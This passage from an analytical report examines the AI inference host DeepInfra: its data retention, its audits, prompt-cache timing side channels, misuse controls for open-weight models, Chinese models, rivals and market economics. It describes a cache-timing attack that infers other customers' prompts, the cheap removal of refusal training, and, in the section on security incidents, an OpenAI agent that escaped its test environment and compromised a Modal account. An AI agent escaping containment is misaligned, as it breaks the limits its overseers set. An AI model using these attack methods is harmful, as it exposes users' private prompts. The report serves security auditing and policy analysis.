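| Automatic KV cache | Until a period of inactivity, length not stated |
| Paid KV cache | Five minutes or an hour, renewable |
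| Generated images | "A short period" |
| Bulk jobs | A short period after it returns the results, possibly encrypted on disk |
| Copies for solving a support problem | Up to 30 days after the fix, with the customer's written permission |
| Request counts, times and billing data | No limit stated |
| Records required by law or for dealing with fraud, security incidents and abuse | No limit stated |
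| Requests to Claude or Gemini | Anthropic's or Google's rules apply |

The last row is easy to miss because customers call these models through the same API. If a customer changes the model name from Kimi K3 to Gemini, DeepInfra's promise no longer applies, and Google logs prompts and answers for a limited time to look for breaches of its rules.

DeepInfra's documents are slightly inconsistent about logging. Its data privacy page reserves the right to log "a small portion of requests" for debugging or security. The terms, which override every other DeepInfra page on this point, allow copies for debugging only with the customer's written permission. So DeepInfra seems to need permission to log requests for debugging, but not for security.

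If DeepInfra broke the promise, its terms would cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous six months. A customer who spends $500 a month on a support chatbot could claim at most $3,000, however sensitive the leaked chats were.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

Customers can't see whether DeepInfra deletes their prompts, so they rely partly on outside auditors. SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests samples from a period of several months, for example to check whether former employees lost their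 access promptly.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company has assessed its risks and chosen controls to deal with them, and that it reviews them regularly. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Both are decent evidence that a company takes ordinary security seriously, but neither requires an auditor to confirm that every prompt is deleted on time. The company also chooses the scope, which may leave out a new product or data centre. Neither covers whether a model gives accurate answers or helps criminals.

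Kanapin described DeepInfra as "SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certified", although strictly a SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate. DeepInfra's *Privacy Policy* makes the weaker claim that its security measures "comply with" both standards. Neither source gives the type or scope of the SOC 2 report. SemiAnalysis' reviewers had listed the security attestation among the things DeepInfra should fix, so a customer with sensitive data should ask for the full report.

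The privacy policy also names Nikola Borisov, the chief executive, as data protection officer. European regulators' guidance lists chief executive among the jobs likely to conflict with that role, because the officer is supposed to check management's decisions independently. The arrangement is understandable in a company of about 30 people, but it provides little independent oversight.

### Is a stored cache stored data?

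It makes sense to treat a KV cache as customer data, even though it contains numbers rather than text. An open model's weights are public, so someone who copied a cache could in principle recover the prompt one token at a time by trying every possible token and seeing which one reproduces the stored numbers.

According to *Introducing Prompt Cache Retention* (2026), DeepInfra started selling guaranteed cache retention on 5 August 2026. Kanapin had advertised zero retention three months earlier. The October terms reconcile the two by listing paid retention as an exception that the customer chooses. Customers can renew the retention period, so an agent that renews it every half hour could keep the same prompt cached all day.

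This fits the promise as DeepInfra defines it, though not the everyday meaning of "zero". The extra risk is probably small for most customers, because the cache belongs to their own account and expires soon after they stop renewing it.

The free automatic cache may be a bigger problem for a customer whose own rules forbid any retention, because it also outlasts the request and the customer doesn't have to ask for it. The terms allow DeepInfra to hold the cache "temporarily in memory" and use it only to serve requests, but DeepInfra doesn't say when it expires or describe a way to turn it off. Microsoft is more specific about its default cache, which it usually clears after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and always within an hour of the last use.

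### How response times can reveal a prompt

A provider could save computing by sharing one cache among all its customers, since many of them use the same standard texts. But a cached prompt gets a faster answer, so an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the first token. If the token arrives unusually quickly, somebody has probably sent a prompt with the same opening recently.

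Suppose a law firm uses a long, widely available template that starts with the names of two merging companies. An attacker could try the template with different pairs of names. A wrong pair breaks the match almost immediately, and the right pair matches thousands of tokens, so the difference in time is large. The attacker would learn that someone was working on that merger, though not who.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and early October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account, playing the attacker, sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and recorded the time to the first token. For comparison, it also sent new prompts that couldn't be in any cache. The researchers collected 250 response times for each kind of prompt,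 and counted a difference between the two sets only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including DeepInfra, different customers shared a cache.

The DeepInfra test used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured how well the times separated likely cache hits from misses, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. DeepInfra scored 0.84, the third highest of the seven, behind Replicate at 1.00 and Perplexity at 0.90. Fireworks scored just under 0.8. The leak showed up at DeepInfra after the victim had sent the prompt at most five times, and each test cost less than $10.

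The practical danger was limited. In further tests on other providers, the attack worked fairly consistently on prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens but was close to chance on very short ones. The researchers also couldn't extract an unknown prompt token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and each guess entered the cache itself, which spoiled repeat measurements. They thought filling in the blanks of a known template might be easier.

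One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a DeepInfra competitor in which the audit found no problems. The paper discloses his connection to Together and states that the company had no influence on the work. The audit used the same method for every provider, and its code and data are public, so there's little reason to doubt the result.

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers about the leak in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, but the paper doesn't list them all. DeepInfra now says its caches are "per-model and per-account", which would stop this leak between customers. It has very likely fixed the problem, but the only evidence is its own documentation.

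A customer can check this without timing responses, because DeepInfra now reports the number of cached tokens with each answer. When one account sends a long, unusual prompt and a second account then repeats it, the second should see zero cached tokens if the accounts' caches are separate. Gu and colleagues used this kind of count to confirm that DeepSeek kept its users' caches separate. DeepInfra's terms forbid testing the service for vulnerabilities without written consent, so the customer should ask first.

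Separate accounts don't protect the users of one app from each other. A chat service with a million users may send all their prompts through a single DeepInfra account, and one user could measure response times in the app to detect another's prompts. For the paid cache, DeepInfra limits reuse to requests with the same cache key, a label that the customer's program attaches. An app can reduce the risk by giving each user a different key. It could also start every prompt with a random code for each user, which stops different users' prompts from matching, but users would no longer share the cache for common instructions.

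### Who can limit misuse of an open-weight model?

A model's developer can limit misuse before anyone else does, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by forbidding certain uses in the licence. By 2023, all ten leading developers covered in Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) had published rules on use, but most disclosed little about how they applied them.

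Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back or see how people use them, and other people can train the refusals away. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) gives an example involving Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report says that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% costs about $4,400.

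The host has more control over its own customers. It can refuse to offer a model, screen requests, and close accounts. But someone it bans can move to another host or rent GPUs to run the model themselves. DeepInfra's private deployments also run models that customers have fine-tuned, so the host may not know whether a model still refuses any harmful requests.

The company that builds an application knows the most about its users. It can check ages, filter prompts and answers, limit what an agent's tools can do, and ban users who keep trying to get around the rules. A children's homework app and a tool for security researchers need different filters even if they run on the same model. But some of these companies don't want strict filters. Venice, one of DeepInfra's named customers, advertises looser content rules than ChatGPT's.

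### DeepInfra's rules, and enforcing them without logs

DeepInfra's terms ban illegal, fraudulent and deceptive uses, impersonation, and using the service to store or transmit malware. They also ban use in nuclear facilities, air traffic control, medical devices and weapons systems. This second ban is mostly about reliability, since a failure of the service there could kill someone.

To limit misuse, DeepInfra relies on the general ban on illegal use in its terms and on the models' licences, which customers agree to follow. The terms don't list particular kinds of harmful content, such as instructions for biological weapons. Customers are responsible for what their own users do, and DeepInfra can suspend service to a customer who breaks the rules.

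Detecting misuse is harder. When the police or a victim complains, DeepInfra can't check what a customer asked last month, because it has no logs of prompts. It still has billing records, request times and IP addresses, which can help it spot a stolen API key or a group of fake accounts. But it can tell almost nothing from these records about whether a customer is writing phishing emails or newsletters.

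A no-logging policy still allows automatic screening. DeepInfra could run a small classifier on each prompt while it is in memory and block the dangerous ones without storing any of them. The classifier would miss a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Screening might work better on agents, because a single request late in an agent's task contains most of the evidence. DeepInfra doesn't mention such screening in its terms or on its data privacy page.

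The exception for abuse also lets DeepInfra keep more data than "zero retention" suggests. It may keep records to "detect, investigate, or respond to" abuse, which could include the text of suspicious requests. DeepInfra can therefore investigate a customer it already suspects, and the lack of routine logs mainly makes it harder to notice abuse by others. A customer who cares about privacy might reasonably want a time limit on the abuse records and a narrower definition of abuse.

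### Chinese models on American servers

Many of the models in DeepInfra's catalogue come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. Using one through its developer's own service can mean sending prompts to a company under Chinese law. When the same weights run on DeepInfra's machines, the developer doesn't receive the prompts.

According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the House committees concluded that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers. But DeepInfra's newest site is in Toronto, and its terms let it relocate its infrastructure unless a customer's order expressly overrides that clause. A customer that needs its data to stay in the United States should get that override in writing.

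Moving the servers doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the model may still avoid topics that are sensitive in China or give slanted answers about them. When the committees opened their inquiry in April 2026, they raised censorship as well as data security in their letters, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Bot Mutiny also mentions research, cited in the committees' report, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt referred to politically sensitive subjects. That could hurt a customer who never asks about politics but whose files mention Tibet, for example.

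A model's behaviour can also put customers' data at risk, wherever the GPUs are. A chatbot can only return text, but an agent may be able to browse the web and run commands, so it could send a file to the wrong address or write code with a security hole. Limiting the agent's network access and reviewing its code help reduce these risks, and both are sensible with models from any country.

Open weights make some of this easier to check, because researchers can test the exact model that a company uses, and it stays the same unless someone modifies it. But a test can miss behaviour that appears only with rare prompts, which is one of the committees' concerns.

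### The House report and the companies' replies

The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November 2026. They used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), from the news site The Record, reports that the chairmen found companies adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year. The best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed.

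The report makes 12 recommendations, which have no legal force. The chairmen want a national effort to build competitive American open models, and they want Chinese ones tested systematically. They propose a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk jobs in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver for the federal ban. An ordinary business could keep using Kimi through DeepInfra, but a federal contractor might have to switch to an American model for its government work.

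The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. DoorDash's evidence suggests that models are usually easier to replace. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000. It told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. On a service like DeepInfra, switching models requires changing one line, and the work is in testing the new model.

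A model that someone has retrained and renamed is much harder to trace than a radio on a mast. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer worked it out.

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment on the report.

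The day before the chairmen published, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported Airbnb's public defence in *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). Airbnb said that the great majority of its AI use relies on American models, and that it runs open versions of Chinese models through approved American providers. This answers the worry about data but not the one about the models' behaviour. In the same article, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to turning trade and technology into political issues.

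Airbnb was responding to a proposal that might affect more companies than the chairmen's recommendations would. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the administration was considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support inside the government. DeepInfra's direct customers could comply easily, because they choose each model by name. A company that buys finished software might not know whether it uses a Chinese model, as Cursor's users didn't with Composer 2.

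## How does DeepInfra compare with its rivals?

DeepInfra's rivals run many of the same open-weight models, and most have much more money. Its $107 million round was small by 2026 standards.

Baseten, a San Francisco company founded in 2019, raised the most. On 18 June, *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was finalising a $1.5 billion round. Some investors were buying at a valuation of $11 billion and others at $13 billion, which lets a start-up advertise the higher number. Baseten announced on 22 June that the round had closed (Law360, *AI Inference Biz Raises $1.5B In Series F Funding Round*). On 3 December it announced another $3 billion, again at two prices. *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) and *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı* (Webrazzi, 2026) give the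 same figures.

Law firms confirmed two large funding rounds in July. Latham & Watkins (2026) advised Together AI on its $800 million Series C, and Fireworks AI raised over $1.5 billion in its Series D, according to Orrick's *Fireworks AI Closes Over $1.5 Billion in Series D Funding* (2026). In October, Business Insider reported that Fireworks was in talks to raise more money at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and the company declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026). There was no sign of a deal by early December.

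Details of the other rounds come from company announcements or news reports. Modal runs models and code for developers, and *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers its October round. Fal hosts image, video and audio models, and *AI inference startup Fal doubles its value to $16B* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers its November round. Gimlet Labs spreads each model over several kinds of chip and announced its round in *Announcing Gimlet's Series B* (Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Runpod rents GPUs to developers and, according to Dina, turned down buyout offers of more than $500 million before it raised money in June.

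| Company | Month in 2026 | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | May | $107 million | about $263 million (Forge's estimate) | $15 million to $60 million (estimated from token volume) |
| Runpod | June | $100 million | $1 billion | – |
| Baseten | June | $1.5 billion | $11 billion and $13 billion | $600 million in March (Sacra's estimate) |
| Together AI | July | $800 million | $8.3 billion | $1 billion in February (Sacra's estimate) |
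| Fireworks | July | $1.505 billion | $17.5 billion | over $1 billion |
| Gimlet Labs | September | $300 million | – | – |
| Modal | October | $750 million | $15.75 billion | over $1 billion |
| Fal | November | $1.3 billion | $16 billion | – |
| Baseten | December | $3 billion | $26 billion and $30 billion | three times its level in June |

The rivals' rounds in the table add up to about $9.3 billion, or 86 times what DeepInfra raised.

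DeepInfra's revenue tripled in about four months, but growth this fast seems to have been common among inference companies in 2026. Sacra estimates that Baseten's revenue tripled in three months, from $200 million in December 2025 to $600 million in March. Modal's usage tripled in the five months before its October funding round.

Investors may have paid a bit less for each dollar of DeepInfra's revenue than for each dollar of its rivals'. If DeepInfra's tokens brought in $15 million to $60 million a year, its valuation was roughly 4 to 17.5 times revenue. Fireworks' valuation was at most 17.5 times its revenue, and Modal's was just under 16 times. Together AI's was about eight times the revenue given in Sacra's *Together AI*, or seven times the $1.15 billion in annual bookings that Verdict reports. (Bookings are what customers have agreed to pay, which can be more than revenue.)

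DeepInfra also raised its money before valuations rose sharply. Modal's more than tripled between May and October, and Fal's doubled between April and November. If DeepInfra has kept growing, it could probably raise money at a much higher valuation now.

NVIDIA's investment in DeepInfra says little about which host NVIDIA expects to win, because it also backed Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten in 2026.

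### Owning, renting and routing

Several of the richest rivals don't own most of their GPUs. Baseten rents from about 20 cloud providers, according to Dina, and runs its own software on top. Modal uses spare capacity from more than 20. Fireworks also rents. Renting lets a company grow without buying hardware first and look for GPUs wherever a cloud has some free. But its software has to work across different machines and networks, and the company pays more when rents rise, as they did in 2026.

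Renting may be temporary. Baseten's chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, has said the company plans to buy its own data centre capacity, according to Faisal. At the roughly $66,000 per B300 that DeepInfra's cluster prices imply, $3 billion would buy about 45,000 GPUs, while DeepInfra's whole round would buy about 1,600. So rivals can buy their own hardware too, on a much larger scale, if owning it turns out to matter.

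*Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* (Sean, 2026) distinguishes selling inference from owning GPUs. Inference sellers charge for tokens or for keeping a GPU ready, while GPU owners mostly earn money from customers who commit to capacity. DeepInfra does both, so it keeps the profit that a seller renting GPUs would pay to their owner, but it also takes the loss if the hardware becomes obsolete.

Other companies focus more on software and services. Together AI combines GPUs with its own software to run models more efficiently. It claims savings of up to 80% on popular models, according to The Next Web's *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C*. Baseten sends its researchers and engineers to help customers train and tune their models, according to its *Announcing our Series F*. It has also bought Parsed, which works on reinforcement learning, and Blaxel, which builds infrastructure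 for agents.

Modal sells isolated machines where agents can run the code they write. This product alone brings in $300 million a year, at least five times DeepInfra's estimated total revenue in May. DeepInfra now sells something similar, but it entered the market late, and Modal has already started close to three billion of these machines.

Gimlet Labs makes software that splits a model into parts and runs each on the type of chip that suits it. For example, prefill might run on chips with a lot of arithmetic capacity and decode on chips with fast memory. If one type is busy, the software can move work to another. Asgar and colleagues claim this makes models 5 to 10 times faster for the same power, or increases throughput by a similar factor at the same speed.

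Those are Gimlet's own figures, but the supply of power limits new data centres, so even half the claimed gain would be valuable. Gimlet says it is scaling to hundreds of megawatts, while DeepInfra's Toronto site has 1.7. Some other companies also avoid depending on NVIDIA. Groq and Cerebras designed their own chips, and TensorWave, valued at close to $1.5 billion according to The Next Web, built its cloud on AMD's. If one of these approaches became much cheaper, DeepInfra would find it harder to benefit because it has invested in NVIDIA's GPUs.

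Routing services such as OpenRouter need few GPUs of their own and make their money from a small fee. They can send DeepInfra a lot of traffic from customers it didn't have to find. But those customers have their accounts with the router, which can move them to another host without their noticing.

The large clouds compete with DeepInfra by selling hosted models to their existing customers, but they also rent GPUs to specialists like Baseten. A cloud can therefore gain from the growth of inference even when a specialist wins the customer. The developers of closed models have a different advantage. Anthropic gets paid when a customer uses Claude, even if the customer buys it through DeepInfra. Moonshot and DeepSeek have given up that advantage on their open-weight models.

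### Is hosting open models a commodity?

Buyers consider a commodity, such as wheat of a given grade, interchangeable between sellers, so they mostly choose on price. If hosting an open-weight model is a commodity, hosts should charge similar prices, customers should switch easily, and profits should be low unless supply is short.

Hosts' prices look similar. Li and colleagues found that most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's price for popular models, mainly in China, and DeepInfra charges 5% less than Moonshot for Kimi K3. But hosts may be copying the developer's price and competing on other things. If they were competing hard on price, hosts with lower costs would undercut the developer by more than 5%.

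DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a better example of price competition. In September 2026, DeepInfra charged 0.36 cents for a request with 10,000 uncached input tokens and 500 output tokens. By 24 November the price had fallen to 0.23 cents, or 0.16 cents with a promotional discount. Three years earlier, a request of that size to Llama 2, a far weaker model, would have cost about one cent.

DeepInfra's hourly GPU prices rose by 20% to 67% between August and November, so it was cutting token prices while the GPUs that produce them were becoming more valuable. Better software may have reduced the cost of each token, but without competition DeepInfra would have had little reason to pass the saving on. It may also have been following a price cut by DeepSeek.

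Routing services strengthen this competition by making it easier to compare hosts' prices and switch between them. OpenRouter shows what different hosts charge for the same model, and a customer can let it pick a cheap one. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open weights, also passes requests to outside hosts. Without such services, a customer would have to check each host's prices and open an account with each one.

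Large customers also use more than one provider. The coding tool Cursor appears on the customer lists of Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI. Notion and the legal AI company Harvey use both Fireworks and Baseten, and DoorDash uses Fireworks and Modal. They may use each company for a different job, but a customer that already has two suppliers can move work between them more easily than one that has to set up a new supplier, and it can ask for a better price.

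Fireworks' gross margin, however, is high for a commodity business. It is about 50%, according to Sacra, and the company is aiming for 60%. This means Fireworks keeps about 50 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for GPUs and other direct costs, while subscription software companies usually keep 70 cents or more. Gross margin excludes research and most staff costs, so Fireworks could still be losing money overall. The GPU shortage may also be keeping margins high, since customers can't easily leave if other providers have no spare capacity.

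Fireworks' revenue per token also nearly doubled in a year, although revenue per unit usually falls when a product becomes a commodity. The likely reason is that more than 95% of its tokens, according to Fireworks, come from models specialised on customers' own data. No public list shows what rivals would charge to run a model that only one company has. The customer may be able to move the weights to another host, but it would have to rebuild the tools used to train and test the model, and tune it again for the new host's machines.

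It therefore makes sense to treat standard and customised models as separate markets. Hosting a popular standard model is already close to a commodity. Hosting a customised one is much less so, because the customer is also paying for engineering help. DeepInfra mainly hosts standard models. It offers private deployments for customised ones, but its team of about 30 can't send engineers to many customers.

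### What can still set a host apart?

Customers will pay extra for a standard model if the cheaper service is slow or keeps failing. Tests have found large differences between hosts in timeouts and malformed tool calls. The time an agent's user loses to a failed request can be worth far more than the tokens, so the host with the lowest price per token isn't always the cheapest one for finishing a task.

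Two of DeepInfra's rivals have had security incidents. On 9 October, Fireworks disclosed that an intruder had used internal credentials to enter its systems. A small number of customers' API keys may have leaked, according to 凤凰网, though Fireworks said nobody had accessed its models or data. In July, Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment had compromised a Modal account. A bank choosing a host will care more about such incidents than about a 5% price difference. It will also want a contract that guarantees a level of service and provides compensation if the host falls short.

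DeepInfra looks weaker than a large cloud on contracts and security reviews, because its standard terms set a low liability cap and SemiAnalysis has criticized its security attestation. It may offer better terms in private contracts. The incidents at Fireworks and Modal show that a larger company isn't automatically safer.

Low cost is DeepInfra's best way to stand out. The cheapest producer can do very well in a commodity market, because it still makes money at prices that force others out. Owning GPUs helps, but it saves only an estimated 17% or so compared with a three-year rental, before interest. A larger rival might cancel that out by negotiating lower hardware prices or filling its batches better. Fireworks reported more than 50 times as many tokens as DeepInfra, and large mixture-of-experts models become much cheaper to run with heavy traffic. DeepInfra probably has low costs, but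 there's no good evidence that they are the lowest.

### Will inference take most of the computing?

The case for investing in any of these companies depends on demand continuing to grow. DeepInfra cited Deloitte's estimate that inference could take about two-thirds of computing in 2026.

This is hard to check because the largest AI companies don't publish how they divide their computing. The line between training and inference is also blurry. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and the training program adjusts it to make the better ones more likely. The GPU runs inference to generate the answers, but the purpose is training. Inference's share of computing could change a lot depending on how this work is counted.

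There is better evidence that inference is growing quickly. Asgar and colleagues report that monthly token generation rose sixfold in twelve months. They don't explain how they measured this, but the figure is consistent with the near-tripling of daily tokens at Fireworks and the much faster growth at smaller companies. Baseten reported that its inference volume had grown 40-fold in the year to June, while its revenue grew 20-fold.

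If inference and training each took half of all computing and training stayed the same, inference would have to double to reach two-thirds of the total. A sixfold rise in tokens could easily be enough. But training has presumably grown too, and tokens are a poor measure of computing because so many come from a cache. Deloitte's estimate is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to say more.

Even if the figure for inference's share of computing is right, it doesn't measure how much DeepInfra can sell. Much of the world's inference uses closed models, on GPUs that the models' developers or the large clouds control. DeepInfra can resell a few of these models, but its own hardware can run only models whose weights it can get. If more people used ChatGPT, inference's share of computing would rise without bringing DeepInfra any customers.

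Growth may also slow. Asgar and colleagues mention projections of another 20-fold increase in tokens by 2030, which works out to a little more than doubling each year, compared with sixfold growth over the past year. Companies that buy GPUs expecting the current pace to last could end up with too many.

### Have open-weight models caught up?

DeepInfra's market also depends on how good open-weight models are. Fireworks wrote in July that open models "rapidly approach" the best closed ones. In its June press release, Baseten (2026) described open and closed models as converging in capability, but its blog post on the round makes the more modest claim that open-weight models are now "serious alternatives" for businesses. Both rivals make money when customers switch to open models, so they have a reason to be optimistic.

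In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. The gap matters most for work at the edge of what models can do, such as a long programming project, where a slightly better model may finish a job that the other can't. It matters much less for a task like summarising a support call, which an open model can probably do now if a closed one did it well enough last year.

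Open-weight models can be used for more work even if they never catch up with closed ones. Each month they become good enough for some new tasks, and customers with those tasks have little reason to keep paying more for a closed model. The gap would hurt hosts more if customers spent mainly on the newest abilities.

Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale, but Airbnb says it relies mostly on American ones. According to Dina, Srivastava told the Wall Street Journal that customers increasingly mix open and proprietary models. This helps DeepInfra, because companies can use its service without giving up Claude or GPT entirely.

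Companies have reasons besides price to switch to open models. *Baseten*, by Blackbird, one of Baseten's investors, argues that the leading developers have begun to compete with their own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, for example, so a company that makes a coding tool and pays for their models is helping to fund its competitors. It can avoid this by building on an open-weight model, as Cursor's maker did when it based Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. Blackbird profits if more companies do the same, but the conflict of interest it describes is real.

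### Depending on other companies' models

DeepInfra doesn't train the models that attract most of its customers. This saves it the cost of training and lets it add whichever model is popular that month. But it also means DeepInfra depends on a few developers, many of them Chinese, to keep publishing good weights.

Developers have reasons both for and against publishing their models. Publishing makes a developer famous and gets many people to build on its models, but it also lets hosts compete with the developer by selling those models. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, say they have paid no Chinese developer. A developer under pressure to make money might delay its releases, keep its best model private, or require commercial hosts to pay for a licence. Moonshot planned a head start of at most eleven days with Kimi K3. A six-month head start would hurt hosts much more, because customers who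 wanted the newest model would have time to get used to buying it from Moonshot.

DeepInfra would keep its existing models, but they would get steadily less competitive. It could also turn to other developers, such as Mistral in France or NVIDIA, which publishes its own open models. NVIDIA has an unusually good reason to keep publishing them, because anyone who runs an open model needs GPUs.

American policy is a separate risk. If Congress followed the House chairmen's recommendations, federal contractors would need alternatives to Chinese models, and cautious companies might want them too. DeepInfra could offer American open models, but the best trails several Chinese ones, so some customers would probably switch to a closed model.

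These risks affect every host of open-weight models, but some more than others. A company that trains customised models can keep improving an old one for its customers if developers stop releasing new weights. DeepInfra would have more trouble, since it relies on selling the latest standard models cheaply. Reselling Claude and Gemini wouldn't replace that business, because Anthropic and Google set the price DeepInfra pays for them and its own GPUs would be used less.
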